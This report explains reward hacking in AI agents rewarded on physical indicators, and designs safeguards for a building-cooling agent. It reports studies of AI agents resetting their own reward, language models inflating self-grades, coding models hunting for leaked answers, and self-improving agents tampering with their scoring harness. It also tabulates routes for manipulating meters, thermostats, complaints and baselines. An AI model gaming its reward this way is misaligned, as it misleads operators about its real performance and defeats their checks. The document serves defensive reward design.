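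A physical indicator may follow the goal closely while people or an older system are in charge, because they rarely enter situations where the two differ. An AI agent can often choose to enter those situations, and training finds them because it searches for whatever raises the indicator.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving, such as typical human driving. A proxy is a reward that correlates with the true goal in the situations that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimised for the proxy does worse on the true goal than the base policy.

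In one simulation, a few self-driving cars helped to regulate traffic, and the goal was to shorten everyone's journey. The cars were rewarded for average speed, a sensible proxy because faster traffic usually means shorter journeys. After training, they blocked the on-ramps to the highway. This raised the average speed because traffic already on the highway moved faster, but drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

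In another simulation, an agent gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The true reward reflects the patient's health, but the proxy puts more weight on saving money on insulin. The table shows median true rewards in thousands, and numbers closer to zero are better.

| Simulation | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained on the proxy with a penalty | Trained on the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
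| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The penalty in the fourth column discourages the agent from spending its time in situations that were rare under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for it. If r is the correlation under the base policy, and gains are in standard deviations, then:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

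The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the agent's mix of situations and actions has moved from the base policy's. If the agent spends all its time in situations that took up half of the base policy's time, and keeps their relative proportions the same, χ² is 1. If those situations took up only 1/26 of the base policy's time, χ² is 25.

With a correlation of 0.9 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the true gain must be at least 0.63 standard deviations when χ² is 1. When χ² is 25, the formula allows the true result to fall by as much as 1.31 standard deviations, so the high correlation in the old data no longer guarantees any improvement.

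Penalising unusual actions is not enough when small changes add up. In the insulin simulation, an agent could drive the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range by giving slightly less insulin at each step, even though each dose looked almost normal. Agents with a penalty on unusual actions scored −73.4 or −74.8, slightly worse than the base policy. Penalising unusual combinations of glucose level and dose gave the better result in the table. Small changes in a room's temperature also add up over time, so penalising unusual actions is probably not enough for the office agent either.

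The penalty is somewhat harder to use than it looks from the table. The researchers tried several strengths and reported the one that gave the best true reward, but a designer who can see only the proxy couldn't choose the strength that way. A strong penalty also discourages the new strategies that Silver and Sutton hope agents will discover from real-world results, since a very good way to cool an office may look as unusual as a fraudulent one.

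The guarantee also applies only if the agent stays within situations and actions that the base policy sometimes produced. If no building manager ever shifted the thermostat's calibration, nobody can tell from the records what happens when an agent shifts it, even if the reading tracked comfort almost perfectly for decades.

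## What people and AI agents do when rewarded on readings they can move

The best evidence about people comes from air pollution monitoring. Officials in China and the United States face consequences for what pollution monitors record, and they can influence the readings. Satellites observe the same air, so economists can compare the monitor readings with satellite data.

### China's air monitors before and after automation

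China's central government ties local officials' promotions to targets, which now include cleaner air. Local environmental bureaus used to collect the pollution readings and send them to the central government, which didn't validate them. From about 2012, the government connected monitoring stations to a network that publishes readings in real time and triggers an alert when readings from neighbouring stations are inconsistent.

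Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings of PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) just before and just after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, to an average of about 100. Officials had therefore been reporting roughly 65 micrograms when the air held 100.

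The air doesn't seem to have changed. Neither satellite measurements of haze nor the monitors at US consulates showed a jump at the switch. The stations kept the same PM10 instruments, so new equipment can't explain the difference. This points to the measurement route. Regulators told the researchers that officials typically reported selectively or sent in false numbers. The press has also covered officials using a side route, spraying water in front of a monitor, but the researchers think this was less common.

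The jump was even larger, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that waited for their deadline to switch. Cities that switched earlier could have chosen a season when falling pollution would hide the jump. Underreporting also matched the cities' incentives. PM10 determined the official pollution index more than 90 percent of the time. Of two other pollutants that rarely affected the index, reported levels of one rose by 6 percent and the other did not change significantly.

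Of the 74 cities with enough data for separate estimates, 33 showed a statistically significant jump, and underreporting tended to be worse in poorer and more polluted places. The false readings probably affected residents too. Online searches for anti-haze masks roughly tripled after the switch, although publicity about pollution increased at the same time.

### Cleaner air one day in six

In the United States, many particle monitors have run only one day in six to save money. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the monitoring schedule in advance. A county that fails the air quality standard faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal highway money, so it has a reason to keep pollution low on the days the monitors run.

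*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 sites where monitors ran one day in six. Pollution was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days and hardly varied across the five unmonitored days. Few natural causes could produce that pattern, because neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle. Sites with daily monitoring showed no gap. When a one-day-in-six monitor closed, the gap there disappeared because pollution rose on the days it would have run.

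The gap was small on average but larger when more was at stake. It was over 7 percent in counties where fine-particle pollution had exceeded the annual standard in the previous month, and absent where pollution had been far below it. On monitored days, local governments were also 10 percent more likely to issue an air quality warning asking residents to drive less and save energy. This increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings Zou studied, so warnings probably explain only part of the gap. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product factories, which often run below capacity and can presumably cut production for a day.

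This is a side route, because the air at the monitors really was cleaner. But if pollution falls by 1.6 percent on one day in six and doesn't change on the other five, the true average falls by less than 0.3 percent, while the official record shows a drop of 1.6 percent.

Some air pollution monitors seem to miss the most polluted days. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether monitors shut down more often when local governments forecast bad air. One monitor in Jersey City took samples 33 percent less often on days with a pollution alert. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, they found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. Skipping a bad day is a measurement route because it improves the record without improving the air. The timing is suspicious but doesn't establish who turned off a monitor or why.

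### An agent that could reset its own reward

Researchers can give an AI agent a way to cheat and see what changes. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, did this in a simulated grid world where an agent has to pick up a key and get through a locked door. An agent rewarded only for finishing such a task gets very little feedback at first, so Metoyer added an "intrinsic" reward for events that might help along the way: seeing something new, picking up or dropping an object, or opening or closing a door.

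Each kind of event has a "need", a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and falls when the event happens. The added reward at each step is the fall in this total:

total = sum of (weight × need²)

An automated search tried many sets of weights and chose 0.554, 0.632, 0.966 and 0.406 for the four needs. At the start, the total is therefore:

0.5² × (0.554 + 0.632 + 0.966 + 0.406) ≈ 0.64

Metoyer then trained new agents with this reward, half of them with an extra action that set every need to zero. An agent that used this action at the first step received the whole 0.64 at once without doing anything useful. All 20 agents without the action learned to solve the task, but only 4 of the 20 with it did.

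An agent could have reset its needs once and then solved the task, collecting the reward for both, so the reward for resetting doesn't fully explain the failures. Most never learned to do this, probably because picking up the key earned no extra reward once the needs were at zero, so they lacked the guidance the other agents had. Near the end of training, the agents used the reset on 7.9 percent of steps, less often than if they had chosen among their seven actions at random. In a separate group with no added reward, 8 of 20 agents solved the task, so the added reward may have done more harm than good once agents could reset their needs.

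The reset is a measurement route because it changes the numbers used to calculate the reward while the key stays on the floor. None of the 1,560 training runs in Metoyer's search included the reset, so the search could not reject rewards that were vulnerable to it. The experiment covers only one simple task, and the reset had no downside for the agent.

### Language models that grade themselves

Africa, of the UK AI Security Institute, and Ting tested a similar weakness in language models. They trained two small models, each under three conditions, to summarise news articles, do single-digit arithmetic and judge whether film reviews were positive. The table's last column shows how far the models' grades for their own summaries exceeded an external score, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

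| Condition | Model grades itself | Reward depends on | Excess of own grade over external score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External score | – |
| Honest | Yes | External score | 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | Its own grade | 0.92 |

When Llama-3.1-8B was rewarded according to its own grades, it soon received about 0.95 for summaries that an external measure scored at only about 0.05. Its summaries in the control condition scored about 0.20 on the external measure. That measure is based on how closely the wording matches a reference summary, so 0.20 is not as poor a result as it may seem.

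The honest and selfgrade conditions used the same prompts and differed only in what determined the reward, so comparing them separates tampering from ordinary overconfidence, which was already large. Tasks with clear answers left less room for inflation. For film reviews, the excess was about 0.20 even when the model's own grade was its reward.

The other model, Mistral-7B, inflated its grades for arithmetic but still answered about 75 percent of the questions correctly. An operator who checked only whether the agent was still doing its job might miss such tampering. Both models are far smaller than today's leading ones, which might inflate their grades less or do it more subtly.

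### Tampering by more capable systems

In both experiments, the researchers gave the agent an easy way to set its own reward. A more capable system might look for one. In 2024, Denison and colleagues reported in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* that a language model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. They had designed the trials to make tampering possible.

Recent models look for shortcuts much more readily, although the comparison is loose because the shortcuts are milder. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested leading coding models on unfamiliar programming problems in an environment that contained no answers to find. Nearly every model still searched for an existing answer, mostly on the hardest problems. This is reward hacking without tampering, since a copied answer would pass the tests without any change to the grading. Under the three-route model, it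 should be more common on hard problems, where honest work takes more effort and copying takes about the same. Gui argues that the models learned the habit in training environments where answers did leak. If so, removing the answers later keeps the cheating from succeeding, but the models continue to search for them.

Some systems can also rewrite the software that runs and scores them. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) studied published records of five such systems. In each round, a system proposes changes to its own code or working files, and most of the five keep the versions that score better. The paper counted a change as tampering if it compromised how the system ran, scored, selected or recorded its results. An AI auditor found tampering in 18 percent of rounds for AFlow, the lowest rate of the five, and 85 percent for ADAS, the highest.

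Those rates are uncertain. In a test with planted edits, the auditor found 75 percent of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of the harmless edits. If false alarms were independent, it would flag nearly half of all rounds with ten harmless edits and no tampering. But the harmless edits in the test were designed to resemble tampering, so ordinary edits probably cause fewer false alarms. The definition of tampering is also broad enough to include incomplete records and doesn't require intent, so some of the flagged changes may be bugs.

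The changes also lasted, which is more worrying. In the two systems with the longest runs, changes that the auditor flagged in the first ten rounds were still present after 80 to 100 rounds. In one of these systems, HyperAgents, the final best agents had an average of 5.2 flagged changes. Selecting for a high score can preserve an error that raises the score, whether or not anyone intended the error.

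### Detecting tampering from several measurements

Comparing several measurements doesn't expose an agent that has tampered with all of them. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four text datasets for testing whether a language model's internal activity can reveal this kind of tampering.

In one set, a short program may remove a diamond from a vault. Three measurements check whether the diamond is there, and some programs make all three show it as present when it is gone. The detector can learn from simple examples whose measurements are known to be right, and from harder examples that aren't labeled for tampering. It then has to distinguish a vault that still holds its diamond from an empty one that passes all three checks.

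One of the better methods trained the detector on examples where the measurements disagreed. Disagreement suggests that something interfered with at least one measurement, and the traces inside the model might look similar when the interference succeeds on every measurement. Several methods beat simple baselines on the diamond examples. On a more realistic set, where the task was to tell whether a program that passed its tests was correct, none of the new methods improved much on the baselines. The researchers wrote or generated the tampering themselves instead of training a model to tamper, so a real agent might leave different traces.

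Later work on detecting odd behaviour from a model's internal activity gave similarly uneven results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) measures how often a detector ranks an anomalous case above a normal one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average for addition was 0.86 with one model and 0.93 with another, but for questions about population it was 0.91 with the first and 0.49 with the second. An operator therefore can't assume a detector that worked on one agent will work on its replacement.

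### Drying the soil to sell carbon credits

Physical sensors raise the same problem. Some landowners are paid to store carbon in their soil, and buyers can estimate the amount from the light the soil reflects. Drier soil usually looks richer in carbon, so a landowner could dry a field before the measurement and collect payment for carbon that isn't there. Drying does change the reflected light, so a second instrument of the same type would confirm the reading.

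Song, Rolandi and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction*, worked out when several sensors can expose this trick. In their model, each sensor's reading is:

reading = true carbon + sensitivity × drying + noise

Suppose the soil holds 20 grams of carbon per kilogram, and drying it adds 10 to one sensor's reading and 2 to another's, so they read 30 and 22. A buyer who knows that drying affects the first sensor five times as much can use the gap of 8 to work out that the true value is 20. But if drying added 10 to both readings, both sensors would read 30, just as they would if the soil really held 30 grams. Song and colleagues prove that, in such a case, no payment rule based only on the sensors' reports can deter drying without also punishing landowners who really store more carbon.

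The sensors need to respond differently from one another to manipulation. Drying a field shifts nearly all the soil readings together, so having more sensors isn't enough and taking the median doesn't help. In a test based on 37,280 European soil samples, heavy drying made the median of eight estimates overstate carbon by 55 percent. An estimate that allowed for drying was off by about 1 percent on average.

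Allowing for drying made the estimate less accurate when nobody cheated, with a typical error of 57 percent compared with 24 percent for a simple weighted average. The readings are also too noisy to catch many cheats. A test that wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest landowners would catch only 29 percent of those who dried their soil enough to double the most sensitive estimate, and under 8 percent of those whose manipulation was one fifth as large. A landowner would gain $483 from that smaller manipulation. Because detection is so unlikely, deterring it would take a forfeitable deposit of $17,785, more than four times the $4,269 an honest landowner earns from the same plot.

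The "sensors" in this test were eight computer models analysing the same measurement of reflected light. The researchers simulated the effect of moisture because they had no matching wet and dry samples. Landowners might also find other ways to affect the readings, and guarding against each one would require the sensors to differ in another way.

Sensors that count pedestrians have a similar weakness. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) reports that purely statistical detection methods perform much worse when false readings are consistent across sensors. Every method was also slow to detect a false trend that built up over thirty days, because the error in any one hour was smaller than the normal variation. The paper recommends checking readings against physical constraints, such as the fact that people who enter a closed street must also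 leave it. Faked data can imitate the usual correlation between two sensors and still violate these constraints.

### From software to physical instruments

All these experiments with AI agents took place in software, and the cheat in the soil study is a human landowner. The evolved circuit that picked up radio signals used real hardware, but it came from a search over circuit designs, not from an agent deciding what to do.

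The software results are most relevant to what happens after an instrument takes a reading. A thermometer's reading becomes a number in a computer before it determines an agent's reward, and an agent with the right access could change that number. The Chinese officials seem to have done most of their cheating at the same stage, after working instruments had measured the air.

The software results are weaker evidence about side routes, because changing the physical world takes time and energy. Metoyer's agents could reset their needs effortlessly, and each had about two million steps to learn. An agent that adjusted a real building once a minute would need almost four years for two million steps. It could practise in a simulator instead, but it would learn to manipulate the thermostat's reading there only if the simulated thermostat could be manipulated in the same way as a real one. A language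 model might need no practice, since it could read about thermostats in a manual.

The American counties may be a better guide to how agents use side routes. Reducing pollution for a day costs money, and the counties did it mainly when they were at risk of failing the standard. If an agent's side route also takes extra resources, the agent may use it only when its score is close to a threshold that matters. A test run when the score is far from such a threshold could then miss the behavior.

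## Designing a reward on a physical indicator, step by step

Companies and researchers already reward AI agents for saving energy in real buildings. Their results show roughly how much energy an agent can save, and how easily it can get rewarded for something else, such as leaving people cold.

### Agents that run heating and cooling

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent from DeepMind and Google that ran the chillers at two sites for three months each. Chillers make cold water for air conditioning. The agent's reward for each five-minute period was the negative of the energy the chiller plant had used. The agent also had to satisfy 59 constraints on its actions, with no exceptions, and 24 constraints on later sensor readings, for which small violations were allowed.

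The agent and the ordinary controller ran the plant on alternate days. The team discarded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The agent used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the lower figure came from a university campus and the higher one from a mixed-use building, and cautions that two field experiments are not a long-term deployment.

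A newer agent controls air-cooling units in a commercial data centre. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained it on past operating records because experimenting on live servers was too risky. In 2,000 hours of tests, it cut cooling energy by 14 to 21 percent without breaking a safety limit. Its reward starts from a constant and subtracts weighted amounts for the cube of each fan's speed (which is proportional to the fan's power use), for each water valve's opening, and for warm air at two points in the cooling loop. For a temperature T and a limit L, the temperature penalty is proportional to:

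ln(1 + e^(T − L))

The penalty is 0.05 at three degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 3.05 at three degrees above it, so the agent has a reason to back away before it reaches the limit. The reward doesn't use energy meter readings, so the measured saving was a separate check on whether the reward worked.

An agent controlling the heating in an occupied house in Madrid kept most rooms within the residents' chosen temperature ranges from March 24 to April 5, 2026. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) reports no measured saving for that period. The heated floor stores so much warmth that switching between controllers would have made the comparison less clear and might have made the residents uncomfortable.

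Many published savings estimates are doubtful for similar reasons. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers and judged that 71 percent of the field demonstrations used methods that may give unreliable estimates. In the rest, commercial buildings saved an average of 13 percent of their energy costs. Some tests are also short. Guo, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control*, ran an agent for nine days in a mock office with heated mannequins. The agent kept the room comfortable in some situations but not in others.

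Companies are selling such agents anyway. In October 2026, Honeywell introduced a platform whose AI agents can coordinate a building's systems autonomously, according to Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026).

### Stating the goal apart from any reading

Suppose the owner of an office building wants an agent to run the cooling. She could write down that the building should use less electricity than it would have under the old controller, people at their desks should be comfortable, and the equipment should last as long as before. This goal doesn't mention a meter or thermostat, so she can use it to decide whether a clever way of changing a reading counts as success.

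People can be uncomfortable even at a temperature they chose. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, let an agent control the heat pump in an occupied house in Indiana for a month. The occupants reported discomfort three times, and on two of those occasions the house was at 18 °C, the temperature they had asked for at that hour.

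The part about equipment matters because an agent might save a little energy by switching a compressor on and off so often that it wears out. The Madrid team limited its agent to two actions an hour to prevent this.

### Listing the indicators and the routes to each

The owner has four obvious candidates. For each one, she should list the ways an agent could move it, including ways that seem unlikely.

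| Indicator | Intended route | Side route | Measurement route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity meter | Run the chillers and fans more efficiently | Let rooms get hot, or draw cool air from a floor on another meter | Change the factor that converts the meter's signal into kilowatt-hours |
| Wall thermostat | Cool the room | Cool only the air around the thermostat | Shift its calibration |
| Complaints | Keep people comfortable | Make complaining so tedious that people give up | Delete complaints or file them under another heading |
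| Electricity bill | Use less electricity | Move use to cheaper hours without reducing it | Alter the readings the utility receives |

The meter is the best basis for the reward because it measures electricity directly and promptly. The bill arrives weeks late but is useful for checking the meter. Complaints are too easy to suppress, especially if the agent also answers messages from staff, so the owner should treat them only as a warning. The wall thermostat can help the agent run the cooling, but it is a poor measure of comfort because its position is fixed and known.

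### Closing the unwanted routes

The agent needs permission to change temperature settings, fan speeds and valves, but not the meter's settings, the sensor calibrations or the stored readings. A separate computer should calculate the reward from the utility's meter. The drawback is that the agent can't correct a faulty sensor. Luo and colleagues found that temperature sensors drifted over time and then jumped when someone recalibrated them. In the office, a technician would have to recalibrate the sensors and record the date, so that nobody mistakes the jump for a change in performance.

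The reward should cover the whole building's electricity use, because access controls don't stop the agent from drawing cool air from the next floor. Khabbazi and colleagues found that experiments that controlled part of a commercial building reported average energy savings of 27 percent, compared with 13 percent for experiments that controlled whole buildings. They suspect that neighbouring rooms did some of the heating or cooling and that nobody counted the energy those rooms used, which would inflate the reported savings even if no one intended it.

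A whole-building meter also counts lights and computers, which the agent doesn't control. This makes the reward noisier, so the agent needs more days to learn which of its actions helped. If a tenant installs a room full of servers, the agent will appear to have failed until someone adjusts for their electricity use.

If the owner can't prevent the agent from easily manipulating an indicator, she should stop basing the reward on it, however accurate it looks in last year's records.

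### Subtracting the weather

The owner can subtract the effect of the weather by using cooling degree-days, the number of degrees by which the day's average outdoor temperature exceeds a base temperature. With a base of 18 °C, a day that averages 28 °C has 10 cooling degree-days. From past records, she estimates:

expected use = 1,000 kWh + 40 kWh × cooling degree-days

The first 1,000 kWh covers lights, computers and whatever else runs regardless of the weather. With 10 degree-days, expected use is 1,400 kWh. If the building uses 1,260 kWh, the agent has saved 140 kWh, or 10 percent.

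An error in the formula can easily be as large as the saving. If each degree-day really adds 35 kWh instead of 40, expected use on that day is 1,350 kWh and the true saving is only 90 kWh. Random errors average out over many days, but this one recurs on every hot day. The outdoor temperature should come from the weather service, because a thermometer on the roof might sit near the building's exhaust.

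### Keeping the agent away from its own baseline

The formula for expected use is also called a baseline. If the owner calibrates it over 20 days while the agent is already running the cooling, the agent can inflate it by wasting energy. Wasting 100 kWh a day raises expected use on a day with 10 degree-days from 1,400 to 1,500 kWh. After calibration, an agent that behaves exactly like the old controller gets credit for a false saving of 100 kWh a day, and one that really saves 140 kWh gets credit for 240. After 20 days, the false savings equal the 2,000 kWh wasted during calibration.

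A paper mill in Maine earned far more from a similar scheme. In 2007, the mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, joined a programme that paid customers for using less grid electricity than a baseline measured over their first five business days. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) found that the mill turned down its own generator during those days, which raised its daytime purchases from about 16 to 19 megawatts. The extra power cost about $10,000.

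The mill then returned to normal operation and offered to reduce its use on almost every working day. The programme excluded days with accepted offers from later baseline calculations, so the false baseline largely remained in place. The grid operator paid $445,901 for reductions that FERC found had not happened, and the mill received $379,016 of that. The mill had spent less than three cents for each dollar it collected. FERC ordered it to return its share and pay a $5 million penalty.

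FERC has pursued other companies over baselines. Enerwise, a company that organised such reductions, agreed to pay a $780,000 penalty after FERC investigated it for telling a customer to raise its electricity use before a baseline test (Mondaq's *Recent FERC Enforcement Actions and New Proposed Market Rules*). Another mill, Rumford Paper, agreed to pay $10 million and return $2.8 million without admitting or denying FERC's allegations (Akin Gump's *FERC Orders Civil Penalties and Disgorgement for Manipulation*). In *Money for Nothing*, Chen and Kleit (2016) found that baselines can be systematically higher than participants' estimated use, especially for experienced participants, and considered manipulation the likely reason.

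The office's baseline must therefore come from records made before the agent's deployment or from comparable buildings that the agent doesn't control. Old records become a less accurate guide as tenants and equipment change. Comparable buildings reflect some of those changes but never match the office perfectly. The owner can combine the two. If similar buildings used 3 percent less this week than their own formulas predicted, perhaps because many people were on holiday, she can reduce the office's expected use from 1,400 to 1,358 kWh. The saving is then 98 kWh instead of 140.

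She should also be careful about refitting the baseline to the agent's own results. If this year's 1,260 kWh becomes next year's expected use, an agent that keeps saving 140 kWh will earn nothing for it. An agent that plans far enough ahead might save less than it could or waste electricity shortly before each refit.

The people who sell the agent benefit from a high baseline too. Khabbazi and colleagues found higher reported savings when researchers compared a real building with a simulated one. They suggest that researchers might unconsciously tune the simulated baseline in the new controller's favour. An engineer with no stake in the result should fit the office's formula and finalise it before the agent starts.

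### Making comfort a condition for payment

The Indiana house shows why energy savings alone are a poor reward. After adjusting for the weather, Mulayim and colleagues estimated that the agent saved 20.9 percent of the heat pump's energy, though this estimate is very uncertain (95 percent confidence interval 2.6 to 38.4 percent). The house also averaged 18.3 °C, compared with 19.9 °C under ordinary control. When the researchers removed the credit for a colder house, the saving fell to 8.0 percent, so much of the apparent saving probably came from heating the house less.

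One remedy is to subtract a penalty for discomfort from the reward, but the penalty is easy to get wrong. Suppose the agent saves 120 kWh by letting the office run 2 °C too warm for ten hours, which causes 20 degree-hours of discomfort. If the penalty is 5 kWh per degree-hour, the agent gains 20 kWh of reward by overheating people, whereas at 7 kWh per degree-hour it loses 20 kWh.

*Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of prices for discomfort in a simulated house in Brussels. At the lowest prices, the best policy was not to heat at all, which caused 2,390 degree-hours of discomfort in two weeks.

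Strict controllers, which demanded perfect comfort, used between 7 and 33 percent more energy than controllers with the highest price in the main range, and all of them still broke the comfort limits at times. The strict learning agents used 11 to 13 percent more energy than the ordinary controller, while learning agents with the highest price in that range used about 15 percent less and caused less than a quarter of the ordinary controller's discomfort.

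The office's condition should therefore tolerate some warm readings. Suppose the owner places five small temperature loggers at randomly chosen desks each day and scores the agent once a week. She lets s be 1 if up to 5 percent of the readings are outside the comfortable range. It then falls evenly to 0 at 15 percent, because a sudden step would make a tiny change in the readings too valuable. For a five-day week:

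reward = s × saving − (1 − s) × 1,000

| Week | Saving, kWh | Readings outside the range | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient cooling | 700 | 4% | 700 |
| Slightly too little cooling | 900 | 10% | −50 |
| Cooling switched off | 2,000 | 60% | −1,000 |
| Difficult week, people comfortable | −100 | 4% | −100 |

The deduction of 1,000 matters most in the difficult week. If failing the comfort test only reduced the reward to zero, the agent could raise its reward from −100 to zero by switching off the cooling. Between 5 and 15 percent, the agent can still trade comfort for energy savings, but at a steep rate. An agent saving 700 kWh loses about 170 for each extra percentage point of discomfort.

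Once the agent has clearly failed for the week, more discomfort no longer lowers its reward, so the ordinary controller should take over. Luo and colleagues' system similarly returned control to the ordinary controller when it could not find a safe action, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*.

The condition should also exclude heat the agent can't remove. In Madrid, sunlight pushed some rooms above the limit while their heating valves were closed. The owner could leave out hours when the office's cooling is already at full power, but only if a record beyond the agent's control shows that the equipment was running.

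### Choosing where to check

The agent must not control the comfort sensors or know where they will be. If the building has 60 desks and the agent leaves six of them too hot, five fixed sensors might miss all six all summer. Five randomly placed loggers have about a 42 percent chance of landing on at least one hot desk on a given day. If they are moved to new random positions each morning, the chance over five days is about 93 percent.

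The loggers should store their readings until the end of the week. If the agent saw them live, it could work out which desks were being measured that day and cool only those. But with stored readings, the agent receives only one comfort result a week, so it learns more slowly. The sample is also so small that one desk that is too hot all day adds four percentage points to the weekly share. More loggers would make the score fairer but take more work to move around.

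Sensors can disagree without any cheating. In Indiana, the agent relied on a temperature sensor in the return air duct, while the heat pump responded to the thermostat's own sensor elsewhere. The thermostat often stopped the heating earlier than the agent had planned. Before launch, the owner should measure the normal difference between the wall thermostats and the desk loggers so that a new gap is easier to recognise.

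### Adding independent checks

The monthly bill can expose a false meter record if the utility's reading reaches the bill by a separate path. Hiding 100 kWh a day would leave a gap of 3,000 kWh between the record and the bill after 30 days. But the bill can't reveal an inflated baseline, because it shows only what the building used.

To check the baseline, the owner can return the building to its old controller on about one in ten days, chosen at random. If the formula's daily error has a standard deviation of 50 kWh, the average error over ten such days should be within about 16 kWh of the true average error two times out of three. A baseline that was 100 kWh too high would be obvious, because the old controller would also appear to save 100 kWh. The check gives up a tenth of the savings and takes about 100 working days. The agent shouldn't learn the dates in advance, since it could leave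 the building hot the night before and make the old controller look worse.

The system should also confirm that equipment carried out each command. Mulayim and colleagues warn that if a connection fails and the agent's records show a change that never happened, the agent learns from a false example. They recommend reading the setting back from the thermostat before using the data. The Madrid team's wireless relays, which were in metal cabinets, sometimes lost their connection and left valves in the wrong position until the next command half an hour later.

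### Testing the reward before launch

Before the agent starts, the owner should ask a few people to try to raise the reward without saving electricity or keeping anyone comfortable. The team should include someone who knows the cooling equipment and someone who knows the software. They should record what each method costs and how much it changes the reading. In this hypothetical example, they test an early version of the design, which has a baseline calibrated after installation, a thermometer on the roof and a separate meter for each floor.

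| Method | Cost per 100 kWh of false saving | What the agent would lose in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Waste electricity during a 20-day calibration, then collect for 250 days | 8 kWh | Nothing, because rewards haven't started |
| Blow warm exhaust over the roof thermometer, adding 2.5 degree-days | 5 kWh of fan power | 5 kWh |
| Draw cool air from a floor on another meter | 95 kWh on the other floor | Nothing |
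| Change the meter's conversion factor | Two hours of work once, then almost nothing | Nothing |

The last two columns differ because much of the cost falls on someone else or never enters the reward. The third method would not lower the agent's reward, even though it wastes nearly as much electricity as it hides.

Before deployment, Luo and colleagues also tested whether their model's predictions changed sensibly when they altered a setting, because some models had learned to ignore the agent's actions. The office agent needs this test too, but the test only shows whether the agent has learned how the equipment responds. A team trying to cheat may find ways to do so that the agent's designers never considered.

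The team should try small manipulations near the limits as well as large ones. An agent with 6 percent of comfort readings outside the range has more to gain from hiding one warm desk than an agent with 2 percent.

### Why a high price may not stop an agent

Making manipulation harder or riskier can work well with people. A building manager who changes the meter's conversion factor spends two hours on it and risks losing their job, which may be enough to deter them. An agent with the same access could make the change in seconds, and the threat of dismissal wouldn't deter it unless the designer made dismissal reduce its reward.

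The designer could subtract 3,000 from the reward whenever an inspector finds tampering. If inspectors catch 5 percent of attempts, the expected loss is 150, which outweighs a gain of 100. But if they catch a subtler method only 1 percent of the time, its expected loss is 30, which is less than the gain, so training would favour that method. A larger penalty might deter it too but, like a large forfeit, would do more harm when an inspector makes a mistake.

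A deterrent works better when tampering automatically lowers the agent's reward. If the owner moved the outdoor thermometer so far from the exhaust that shifting its reading by 2.5 °C took 150 kWh of fan power, the agent would lose 50 kWh on balance by trying. Changing a number in a database takes no comparable energy, so the owner should remove the agent's access to the meter settings instead of relying on a penalty for changing them.

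She can close the other routes in the table by using the old baseline, the weather service's temperatures and a meter for the whole building. The team should then repeat the test on the revised design, because each safeguard may open a new route.

### What the safeguards cost

Saving 140 kWh on each of 250 working days adds up to 35,000 kWh a year, worth $5,250 at 15 cents per kWh. The actual saving is probably smaller because many days are cooler. If moving the loggers takes 15 minutes a day at $40 an hour, it costs $2,500 a year, almost half of the $5,250.

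| Safeguard | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Whole-building meter | A noisier reward |
| Baseline from before deployment | Growing errors as the building changes |
| Random comfort checks, scored weekly | About $2,500 a year and slower learning |
| Old controller on one day in ten | About $525 a year in lost savings |
| No access to calibration or records | A technician's time whenever a sensor drifts |
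| Attempts to cheat before launch | A later start and several days of skilled work |

A small office might do better to keep its old controller. The same safeguards would be much easier to justify in a building that used twenty times as much electricity. They would be even harder to justify in a home than in a small office. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that one day of an engineer's time could cost more than $1,000, equal to several years of energy savings in a typical house.

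### Recognising failure and stopping

Some signs of failure appear in the energy data. The owner should investigate if the recorded saving rises but the bill doesn't fall, or if the old controller also appears to save electricity on the days it runs. A saving that stays at 100 kWh even on days that need almost no cooling suggests an inflated baseline. Luo and colleagues found that their agent's percentage saving varied with outdoor temperature and cooling demand, as expected if the agent had really changed how the equipment ran.

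The owner could also withhold credit for any saving above 20 percent until an engineer has found the reason, since reliable tests in commercial buildings averaged 13 percent. This would delay the reward for a real saving of that size, but it would limit what the agent could earn from a broken or altered meter.

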